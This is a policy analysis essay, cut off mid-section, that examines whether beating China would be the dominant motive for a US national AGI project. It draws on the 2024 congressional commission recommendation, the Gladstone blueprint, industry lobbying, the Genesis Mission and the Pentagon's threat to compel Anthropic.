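# The US-China AI Race and the Motives of a National AGI Project

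## What a national AGI project is, and what would show its motive

A national AGI project is an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that a government directs, owns in part or largely pays for. AGI means a system at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Private companies do most of the work on AGI in the United States, but a government project has had serious backers since at least 2024, when a congressional commission recommended one modelled on the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the atomic bomb.

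Many people who write about such a project assume that the United States would build AGI to get there before China. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets out ways to make a US government project less dangerous, and expects the project's ultimate goal to be reaching AGI ahead of the country's adversaries. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a more aggressive project, in which Washington takes increasingly direct control of American AI development while working to stop other countries from advancing. These authors assume the motive and go on to other questions, but it is a factual claim that could be wrong.

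The project's motive affects how carefully anyone would run it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that its leaders keep the option of abandoning fast AGI development if they see compelling evidence that they cannot do it safely. Taking that option would delay some growth for leaders who mainly want economic growth, but leaders who mainly want to beat China would be giving up the project's purpose. Barnett and Scher expect a rushed project to leave minimal time for caution and to make problems harder to notice. But the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to get safety right. If he is right, the aims of winning and being careful support each other, at least until the lead runs out.

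### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as a system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A looser definition requires only that the system match people at nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, a single system would qualify if it could do the work of a tax lawyer, a chip designer and most other people with desk jobs about as well as they do.

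Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human expert in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs. Such a system might get through decades of materials science in a year. Superintelligence could follow AGI quickly, because AGI could do AI research. Many copies of it might build better successors, which would build better ones still. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and it is why some of them think a rival a few months behind might never catch up.

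A lead of that kind could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to overpower all rivals. The standard example is a state whose AI finds all of an enemy's missile submarines and disables its launch systems before the enemy can fire. Whether AI could do this is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such an attack even if a superintelligence planned it.

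How much "beating China" is worth depends on what advanced AI will do, and experts disagree about that. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts their views into three camps. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" think the first country to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others, so coming second would be a disaster. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" think humans will lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it, so coming first gains nothing. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the military balance, which makes rivalry with China look more like ordinary economic competition. A president who accepts the dominance doctrine therefore has a reason to launch a crash programme against China that believers in the other two lack.

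Race framing is the practice of describing AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. Rendall and colleagues quote an example from President Trump in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" People who use this framing often don't say what winning consists of. The Intercept (2019) complained that nobody had said what the United States was supposed to beat China at. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a finishing line, which is why there is no such thing as a GDP race, and that a decisive strategic advantage is the only plausible one they can find for AI. They also define racing by its motive, so that a country races to AGI if the wish to get there faster than others is the main reason for its decisions on AI. By that definition, they did not think in 2025 that a race had begun, however much people talked about one. *An AI race for strategic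 advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) had already assessed the risks of the race narrative separately from the risks of an actual race.

Talk can still help to produce a race through a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950, and a common illustration is the competition between Britain and Germany before 1914. Suppose Washington, worried about Chinese cyberattacks, puts its best AI researchers to work in a guarded facility. Beijing, unable to tell whether they are building defences or a weapon, might assume the worst and open its own facility, which American officials could then take as proof that they were right to worry. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive from offensive preparations. This is hard to do with AI because, as Rendall and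 colleagues note, outsiders cannot count it as they can count missiles, and tests of what it can do are unreliable.

### The forms a project could take

The most literal version of a "Manhattan Project for AI" is a secret government programme. As a rough threshold for one, *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) proposes ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, together with a sense of strategic urgency. Unlike some physics experiments, computing does not depend on one giant site, so a government could spread the work over many places or secretly fund private companies to do it.

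A public-private consortium is a more open arrangement, in which the government and several companies share the work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a US-led version that includes American allies, who would contribute money, talent and their control over the supply of advanced chips. According to the paper, companies would take part willingly if they could profit from what they built.

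Part-ownership is less demanding for everyone involved. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50 percent of large AI companies. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, who opposes all such plans, calls equity stakes and profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation and outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation.

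With compelled access, the government owns nothing and orders private companies to serve it. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how this might work under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence. The law also gives the president some control over the distribution of scarce materials. A president might use it to reserve compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) for the government's effort, shutting out every other developer. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this without new backing from Congress or the courts.

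A government's shareholding in an AI company may not show how much control it has. A government with 5 percent of the shares may direct nothing, while one with no shares may decide which models the company trains and who can use them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns for this reason that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it explains. Its example is the confrontation in early 2026 between the Department of War and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of AI, which raised the question of when a government would decide that a company was too important to stay privately owned. A project's form can also change. Barnett and Scher describe a project that starts as a partnership to preserve an American lead and becomes fully nationalized once the government decides that it wants a decisive advantage.

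A national AGI project doesn't have to be a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether merging the West's efforts would do more good than harm, and tentatively opposes a merger because it would concentrate power.

### Motive, justification and effect

People arguing about why a government would build AGI often confuse the motive, the public justification, and the effect of that justification on others. Suppose a president wants the Treasury to own part of a very profitable industry. Voters and senators respond better to warnings about China, so the president's speeches are about China. Congress approves the money, and officials in Beijing read the speeches and enlarge their own programme. The motive is profit, the justification is rivalry, and the effect is a race that nobody intended.

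Something like the middle part of this story may already be happening. Rendall and colleagues think some Americans who talk of a race probably believe in it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat from China. They note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and treats the arms-race story as a political tool that officials and companies use to argue against regulation. Someone who cites China when opposing a bill may mainly want to defeat the bill.

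More generally, public statements call for caution because politicians have an incentive to give whichever reason their audience will accept. Political scientists use the word "securitisation" for the process by which leaders turn an issue into a matter of national survival and so win acceptance for extraordinary measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) explains that a leader cannot do this alone, because legislators or the public have to accept the threat as real. Audiences in Washington are receptive to arguments about rivalry with China, so we would expect these arguments to appear throughout speeches and reports even if the rivalry motivated few of the people who wrote them. This does not prove that the writers are insincere, since people also use arguments they believe.

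A justification can also become a real motive. If China responded to American speeches by racing, a president who had cited the Chinese threat for convenience would soon have good reason to fear it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now, but worry that it may feel compelled to if the race story becomes widely accepted.

### What else could move a project

At least seven other aims could lie behind an American project, and most of them already have a public advocate or a plausible beneficiary.

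The broadest possible motive is economic growth. If AGI can do most human work, a government might want it to raise output and advance medicine, whether or not another country has it. A second possible motive is general military strength. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that, at least where national security was involved, governments have taken control of every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that seriously altered the power of states, and that AI is following the same path. In this account, Chinese competition adds urgency, but a government would want control of AI even without it.

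The desire to control powerful companies often appears together with concern for public safety. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of "oligarchs" to protect people's jobs, freedom and lives. But the two motives can lead to different policies. A well-behaved private company might satisfy an official who is worried about safety, though not one who resents the companies' power.

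The wish for a share of the profits is the most openly stated of these motives. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, June 2026) reported that Trump was looking at government stakes in AI companies to enrich the American people. Prestige is harder to find among stated reasons, though Barnett and Scher observe that past crash programmes served partly to display dominance.

Finally, the companies have interests of their own. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby argued that a government stake would help OpenAI sell its shares to the public, because investors would see it as a sign that Washington was on Altman's side and would make sure the company got contracts. If he is right, some of the pressure for a national project could come from the firms it would supposedly take over.

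### Three tests of a dominant motive

Most large government projects have several motives, so finding that rivalry with China is one of them proves little. The stronger claim tested here is that beating China would be the dominant motive, meaning that it would prevail over other aims when they conflict, and that the project would not go ahead in the same form without it. Three questions help decide whether this claim is true.

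**When beating China conflicts with another aim, which do officials give up?** Chip sales are one example, since every advanced chip that Nvidia sells to China earns money for an American company and adds to Chinese compute. Rendall and colleagues take Washington's repeated loosening of its export controls (government limits on selling technology abroad) as a sign that it has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. That follows only if the officials who made these decisions saw a conflict. An official who thinks that sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American hardware can approve them and still want above all to win. A series of such decisions is better evidence than any single one, especially if officials gave up something they plainly valued.

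**Would the project continue if China fell far behind?** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the case for racing rests partly on the assumption that another country is racing or soon will be. Otherwise, they say, there is no urgent need to hurry. A project that existed to beat China should lose funding, slow down or become less secretive as the threat receded. This can't be tested directly, but there is indirect evidence, such as what supporters say they would do with a long lead and what earlier programmes did when a rival dropped out. The project's survival alone would not prove that it had another motive, because supporters might fear a Chinese recovery, and someone who agreed with Aschenbrenner would continue at a slower pace and use the time for safety work.

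**Does the motive predict the project's form better than other motives do?** People who want different things from AGI will probably want to build it differently. For example, *Keep the Future Human (2023)* rejects a Manhattan Project for AGI out of concern for safety and instead proposes an "Apollo project" for AI that people can control and trust. The table shows the form to expect from each aim and the likely answer to the question about a Chinese collapse.

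| Main aim | Form its holders would favour | If China fell far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Beating China to AGI | One closely guarded effort with pooled chips and researchers; strict export controls | Slows down, opens up or loses funding |
| General military strength | A secret programme, or compelled access for the armed forces | Continues, with other threats in view |
| Economic growth | Many competing companies; public help with power and chips | Continues |
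| Control over powerful companies | Majority ownership, or strong powers to compel | Continues |
| Public safety | Slow work under inspection, perhaps shared with other countries | Continues with less pressure to hurry |
| A share of the profits | Minority stakes in many companies; few limits on sales | Continues while the companies make money |
| Prestige | A public programme with a visible goal | Weakens, unless another rival appears |
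| The companies' own interests | Large contracts and few obligations | Continues under a new justification |

The first two rows are hard to tell apart by the project's form, since a general who wants the strongest possible army and a president who wants to beat China would both ask for secrecy. The question about China falling behind is more useful here. Law and convenience also shape what a government builds. The Defense Production Act already exists and a new agency would need an act of Congress, so an administration in a hurry might compel the companies regardless of what it wanted from them.

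## The reasons given in American documents and by insiders

The best-known official proposal for an American AGI project is the first item in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations with China, called in November 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Cleveland (2024) announced in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* that the members had approved the whole annual report unanimously.

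### The commission's case

The recommendation takes up less than a page. The commissioners ask Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to have the secretary of defence give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves government orders to the front of the queue. The policy analyst Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the government would get priority for every chip Nvidia sells, for chips already in data centres and even for electrical transformers, though it could not seize private property. The only purpose the commissioners give is American leadership in AGI, and they do not mention growth, medicine or safety.

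The commission's chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), where one would expect to find the supporting evidence, supports the claim that China wants to be a leader in AI and to use it in its armed forces, but does not show that China is trying to build AGI. It describes the two countries as about even overall, with a different leader in each technology. On AI, it puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, total compute and models, and calls China's success "mixed". It also lists Chinese military uses of AI, such as unmanned systems, and argues that a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. Ball found that the term "AGI" appears nowhere in the 800-page report outside the recommendation, and tentatively concluded that some of the authors had inserted the proposal as a trial balloon.

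The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar complaint on the day the report came out. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Lovely looked for evidence of this in the report and found none. Lovely also found technical mistakes, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, a company, as a "closed model". The definition of AGI is also unclear, since it first describes systems "as good as or better than" people and then systems that surpass the sharpest minds at every task. The mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the draft, but they have little to do with whether China is racing. The missing evidence is a more serious problem, although a secret Chinese programme might not leave much evidence in public.

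Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, relied on this possibility. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he said that Americans should assume they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and should not count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Military planners often reason like this about unlikely disasters. But the argument applies equally well whatever China is actually doing. On this reasoning, the project would continue even if China seemed to fall far behind, because an official who always assumes a hidden Chinese advance can never learn that the threat has receded.

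When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken first said that it would be better for the American government to have the technology than the Chinese government, then acknowledged "risks along the way". Randall Schriver, the other commissioner in the interview, was not concerned about the administration's light approach to regulation and would have worried more about complacency "as China surged ahead".

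These answers fit a project whose dominant motive is beating China. But the commission's job is to advise Congress on China, so a member who wanted an AGI project for any reason would have had to present it as a China policy. Helberg was also advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces. A large AI programme run through contracts with industry might have been good for Palantir whether or not China was racing, though that doesn't make the quote to Reuters insincere.

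### Aschenbrenner's essay and the 2025 blueprint

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had called for something on this scale five months before the commissioners did, in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays widely read in AI companies and in Washington. The argument starts from the steady growth of AI's abilities as developers use more compute. Aschenbrenner expected this to set off an intelligence explosion, perhaps leading to superintelligence before the end of the decade. He also expected that a shocking demonstration or an accident would eventually make national security agencies see what was at stake, and that presidents would then consider measures that seemed outrageous in 2024, including nationalisation.

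Much of the urgency in Aschenbrenner's essay comes from China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI and that the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy to beat China. But in his forecast, the government finally acts because of the technology's power. A sufficiently frightening demonstration might have that effect even if no Chinese company were close. The essay is therefore weaker evidence for a motive based purely on China than its rhetoric suggests.

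The most detailed plan for a national AGI project is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published in April 2025 by Gladstone AI, a firm that works on the national security risks of AI. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Harris and Harris say the project's top priority would be to establish and keep a substantial lead over China and all other adversaries.

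They argue that this lead is necessary whichever danger one fears most. If the fear is weapons, the country that arrives second may face an insurmountable disadvantage. If the fear is losing control of superintelligence, a long lead leaves time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner argued. If the fear is concentrated power, an American project is preferable because it could have checks and balances, while a Chinese one would in practice answer to Xi Jinping.

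The second argument is the hardest to classify because its ultimate aim is safety, and beating China is a means to it. A person who held only this view would have no reason to hurry if China dropped out, so the rivalry would still explain the project's speed. Harris and Harris come close to saying this. They want better intelligence on Chinese progress partly because it might let the United States choose not to build superintelligence if nobody knows how to control it. They think uncertainty about China rules out that choice now.

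Harris and Harris propose a plan with three parts. The first is to delay China's progress, by methods that they mostly blacked out. The second is to protect American AI companies from espionage. The third is research towards a superintelligence that people can control. This research comes only after the security work, because they believe China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American companies and would steal whatever those companies invented. They think that without better security there is "no lead for us to lose". A purely competitive project might be expected to start with faster research instead.

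They also accept that the project would provoke China. A data centre large enough to train superintelligence would use too much energy to hide, and they expect Beijing to respond by speeding up its own efforts and sabotaging the American one. Critics of race framing worry about this kind of security dilemma, but they argue in reply that private companies approaching superintelligence would provoke the same response and have worse security.

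The blueprint offers more evidence of China's intentions than the commission did. It mainly cites a Chinese announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI infrastructure, which it values at about $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices. It also cites reports that the AI company DeepSeek had required some employees to hand in their passports. Its summary says that China's spending "could be viewed as" a first decisive move towards a national superintelligence strategy, and two sentences later that the race "is already on". The first statement is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the second goes well beyond it. A government might spend that much on data centres to modernise its factories, and might guard a successful company's secrets for commercial reasons.

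Some features of the proposed project have little to do with China. Harris and Harris suggest letting private investors share in the profits, because the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and Congress was unlikely to match that. They want ordinary Americans to benefit eventually from whatever the project can safely release. They also suggest that the Department of Energy own the project, since it has experience with supercomputers and secure facilities. Most of the specialists they interviewed about this doubted that the government could run the work day to day.

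### What Biden's officials said in private

Three days before leaving office in January 2025, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called Axios with a warning about AI. The resulting column, *Behind the Curtain* (2025), is the most direct testimony that an American administration ranked China above everything else. It reported that every background conversation with senior Biden officials came back to China. The officials were also concerned about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but in private they "basically said" that "nothing else matters" and described every move as calculated to stop China from beating the United States in AI.

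Few public documents rank an administration's aims so plainly, and anonymous officials have less reason to try to impress voters. But these officials were talking to journalists, and may have wanted to look tough at the end of a term in which Republicans had accused them of stifling AI companies. The wording is also a paraphrase of several people. Transformer later repeated the last sentence without the word "basically", which makes it look more like a quotation than it is.

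Sullivan's remarks on the record are more mixed. Axios summarised them as a call to beat China on the technology and in setting the world's rules for it, but Sullivan also warned about mass job losses and the spread of lethal weapons, and wanted President Trump to try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI. Three months later, Harris and Harris wrote in the Gladstone blueprint that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China seriously. That claim looks odd given that Sullivan, who had been the most senior such professional in the country, thought cooperation was difficult but vital.

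The officials were also explaining a policy that stopped well short of a national AGI project. According to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), the "Sullivan doctrine" was to stay several generations ahead in semiconductors and AI by putting strong protections, in practice export controls, around a small number of technologies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of the policy, traces two years of measures against Chinese firms to Sullivan's 2022 argument that advanced compute was a national security matter. If the officials meant what they told Axios, a strong wish to beat China was not enough to make them build AGI themselves. Sullivan did tell Axios that people were working out whether the government's relationship with AI companies should involve "something more ambitious" than rules and support.

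### Two meanings of winning

Officials under both Biden and Trump have talked about beating China, but they have often meant different things by it. One meaning is reaching AGI before China does. Transformer reports that this idea took hold among Biden's officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They came to think that AGI might be near and might arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate permanently. On this view, the United States should keep the best chips away from China.

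In the second sense, winning means diffusion, the spread of American AI products around the world. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar, said the United States would have won when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack consists of the chips, data storage and AI models that customers would buy together. Phenomenal World (2025) describes exporting it as the Trump administration's new priority. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks also argued it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own.

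The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combines the language of the first meaning with the goals of the second. It opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, the plan seeks that dominance through wide adoption of American technology. It would remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of data centres, discourage states from regulating AI, and increase government purchases of AI, especially by the Department of Defense. None of these measures would put the government in charge of building AGI.

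For a national AGI project, what officials mean by beating China probably matters more than whether they want to do it. An official who expects the first country with AGI to dominate the rest has an obvious reason to pool the country's chips and researchers. An official who wants the world to buy American AI has reasons not to, since foreign governments might be reluctant to run their hospitals and banks on the products of a secret American weapons programme, and companies are usually better at selling things than government agencies are. Someone could therefore oppose a Manhattan Project because their highest aim in AI policy is to beat China.

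The split between the two administrations isn't clean. The investor Marc Andreessen, who was helping with Trump's transition, had already pressed the second meaning on Sullivan, arguing that the national security adviser should care whether AI applications around the world ran "on American rails". Sullivan told Axios that this was a fair point. People could also cite the same Chinese advance to support different policies. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In Sacks's view, R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because the order had held American companies back. Schriver told Axios that the timing was helpful to an administration considering tighter export controls.

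Both meanings are also part of a broader ambition. Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) compared the stories that the United States, China and the European Union tell about AI. According to a summary from the British International Studies Association, the American story treats leadership in AI as a means of sustaining American global leadership and military superiority, and China as the main competitor threatening it. If that is right, some of the apparent wish to beat China is a wish to stay ahead of every other country, and China is named because it is currently second.

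### How companies promoted the race story

The race story has also been useful to the companies that would build AGI. *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used it to pursue export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One of the four presented much of the material in the Transformer article. The article compares what companies said about China in advertisements, testimony and policy submissions with what they wanted at the time, and follows the jobs, investments and donations that connect the companies to officials.

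The article dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In the same year, according to a New Yorker report cited in the article, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". If the report is accurate, an AI company cited a supposed Chinese national project when asking for American public money seven years before the commission made its proposal.

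Other companies soon cited competition with China too. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which the AI Now Institute quotes from a press photograph, included the response that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Defence suppliers cited the competition to seek more spending. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War".

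The companies' submissions on the AI Action Plan present the threat from China alongside the companies' own requests. OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, cites it in support of every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds similar language in the submissions from Anthropic and Google. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a broader move from deregulation to industrial policy, in which the government helps AI companies grow while trying to hold China back.

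The companies disagree about whether to restrict chip sales to China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily, and he wants tighter controls. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position also suits the company's own business, since controls would hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors and free trade would give Nvidia more customers.

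From evidence like this, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a China racing to superintelligence (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Ó hÉigeartaigh also claims, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the AGI race that does exist is mainly between American companies. Establishing what China is doing requires evidence from China, since a story can be convenient for the people who tell it and still be true. Comparing a company's warnings with its contracts also doesn't show that the warnings won the contracts, because the Pentagon might have spent more on AI after independently reaching the same view of China.

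The article discloses several ties of its own. Shakeel Hashim, one of the paper's authors, edits Transformer. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The article names two organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, the think tank RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, among those that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. The ties don't seem to have softened the account on this point, since it is unflattering to the funder. They are still a reason to check the article against other sources, and the companies' own submissions are the easiest place to start.

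### Sincere fear and useful arguments

Many people who warn about China are surely sincere. Transformer allows that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and people with no financial interest can reach the same conclusion. China is a one-party state that is developing AI for military use and has said it wants to lead the world in the technology. If AGI would give its owner enormous power, it is reasonable to want a democracy to own it, even if China has not yet decided to build it. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* follows this reasoning and proposes that allied countries scale up AI quickly, deny rivals the chips they need, and offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits if they become democracies.

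People with a financial interest in the race may also believe in it. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Someone who really expected a trillion-dollar build-out would have bought those shares, so the fund does not show that the essays were merely advertising for it. Some people who use the race story may never have examined it closely. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that the understandings shared by senators and witnesses included "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests.

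Readers can't distinguish these people from the opportunists by their texts alone, because both have good reason to write the same thing. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it is "an open secret" in Washington that one can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. Remarks that don't help the speaker's case reveal more about motive, such as Sullivan's support for working with Xi, or the blueprint's admitted wish to be able to call the whole thing off. Such remarks are few, and the people who made them either lacked the power to start a national project at the time or were about to lose it.

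## What the US government has done to direct or own frontier AI

As of December 2026, the United States has no publicly known national AGI project. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), mostly with private money, and the government has announced no stake in any of them. The government can block public access to a model, as it did in June 2026 by forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks, but it does not decide what the companies train. A secret programme might exist, but it would need a very large number of advanced chips and many of the few people who know how to build frontier models, and their employers would probably notice them leaving.

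Since September 2026 the administration has called all AI "Super Intelligence", from chatbots to software that reads X-rays, which can give the impression that it is trying to build superintelligence. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the home page for these policies, says the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. The page lists an AI programme for science, faster permits for data centres, exports of American technology, lessons for schoolchildren and a student competition, but no plan to build superintelligence. It also says that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set the world's standards, so winning here means diffusion, as it did for David Sacks.

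In October 2026, a few days after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its heads include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) adds that the force will coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, but that Trump had not said what powers it would have. An intelligence chief and a consumer protection regulator seem better suited to monitoring companies than to running a research programme.

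### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), opens much like the congressional commission's recommendation of a year earlier. Trump writes that America is in a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort comparable "in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order does not name China, but most readers would assume China is the rival.

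The work Trump then assigns differs considerably from the commission's proposal. The Department of Energy is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's huge scientific datasets. Scientists will use this platform to train models for particular fields and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of their research. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems that the platform might help with, and 270 days to try to show it working on one of them. The order does not mention AGI, and a model trained for one field, such as predicting how new alloys behave, could be very useful to engineers without being able to do unrelated work such as tax law.

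Most of the problems officials chose are civilian. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed 18, including childhood cancer, the causes of chronic disease, and how to make electricity cheaper and bridges last longer. Four concern weapons, nuclear deterrence or biological threats. The overall aim is to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

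The order provided no money and made everything depend on funding from Congress. The Energy Department committed more than $320 million in December 2025 and offered another $293 million in March, according to GovConWire (2026). The $5 billion announced in July combines commitments from more than 15 agencies, but the federal contributions that officials itemised come to less than $2 billion. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter, put the research awards at just over $250 million from the Energy Department's budget. The Pentagon expected to contribute more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion the year after, though the larger sum depended on a budget that Congress had not yet passed. NASA's head estimated something over $100 million across several years. Members of a consortium attached to the mission pledged a further $800 million, some of it in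 kind, such as Google's $40 million in cloud credits and use of its AI.

Even the full $5 billion would be less than 2 percent of what the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Genesis would therefore be much too small to count as a Manhattan Project for AI even if its purpose were different.

Congress has not treated it as an emergency either. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion to set up AI supercomputers under a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum and proposed cutting the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13 percent, according to FedScoop. The House spending bill instead gave the Office of Science $1.39 billion more than the president requested and the new AI office nothing, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Some of that money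 could still reach Genesis, which the Office of Science also supports. But legislators who thought the country's survival depended on an AI race would probably have put some money into the supercomputers. In an interview with Zhang, Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge of Genesis, disputed reports that the department was diverting other research money to the mission.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) records that the first year's awards covered 297 projects by October 2026. The first 278 involved 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 of the department's 17 laboratories, and the largest award, $60 million over three years, was for AI and nuclear energy. Japan joined the mission in June through a $1 billion partnership. The mission looks much more like a programme for growth and science, with some weapons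 research and perhaps some prestige, than the closely guarded effort with pooled chips that one would expect from leaders trying to reach AGI before China. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, boasted of a scale that "no one else on the planet can match".

Most of the projects would still make sense if China fell far behind, since a slump in Chinese research would not help an American with cancer. But the rivalry may well help to explain why Trump signed the order and why officials found it easy to defend, without explaining much about how scientists spend the money. The day before the July announcement, Kratsios published a general report on science policy that Skinner (2026) described as predominantly about outcompeting China in AI.

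### The threat to compel Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came closer to taking direct control of a frontier company. On February 24, 2026, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits when it signed the contract, but in January Hegseth had given the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use," which was incompatible with the limits.

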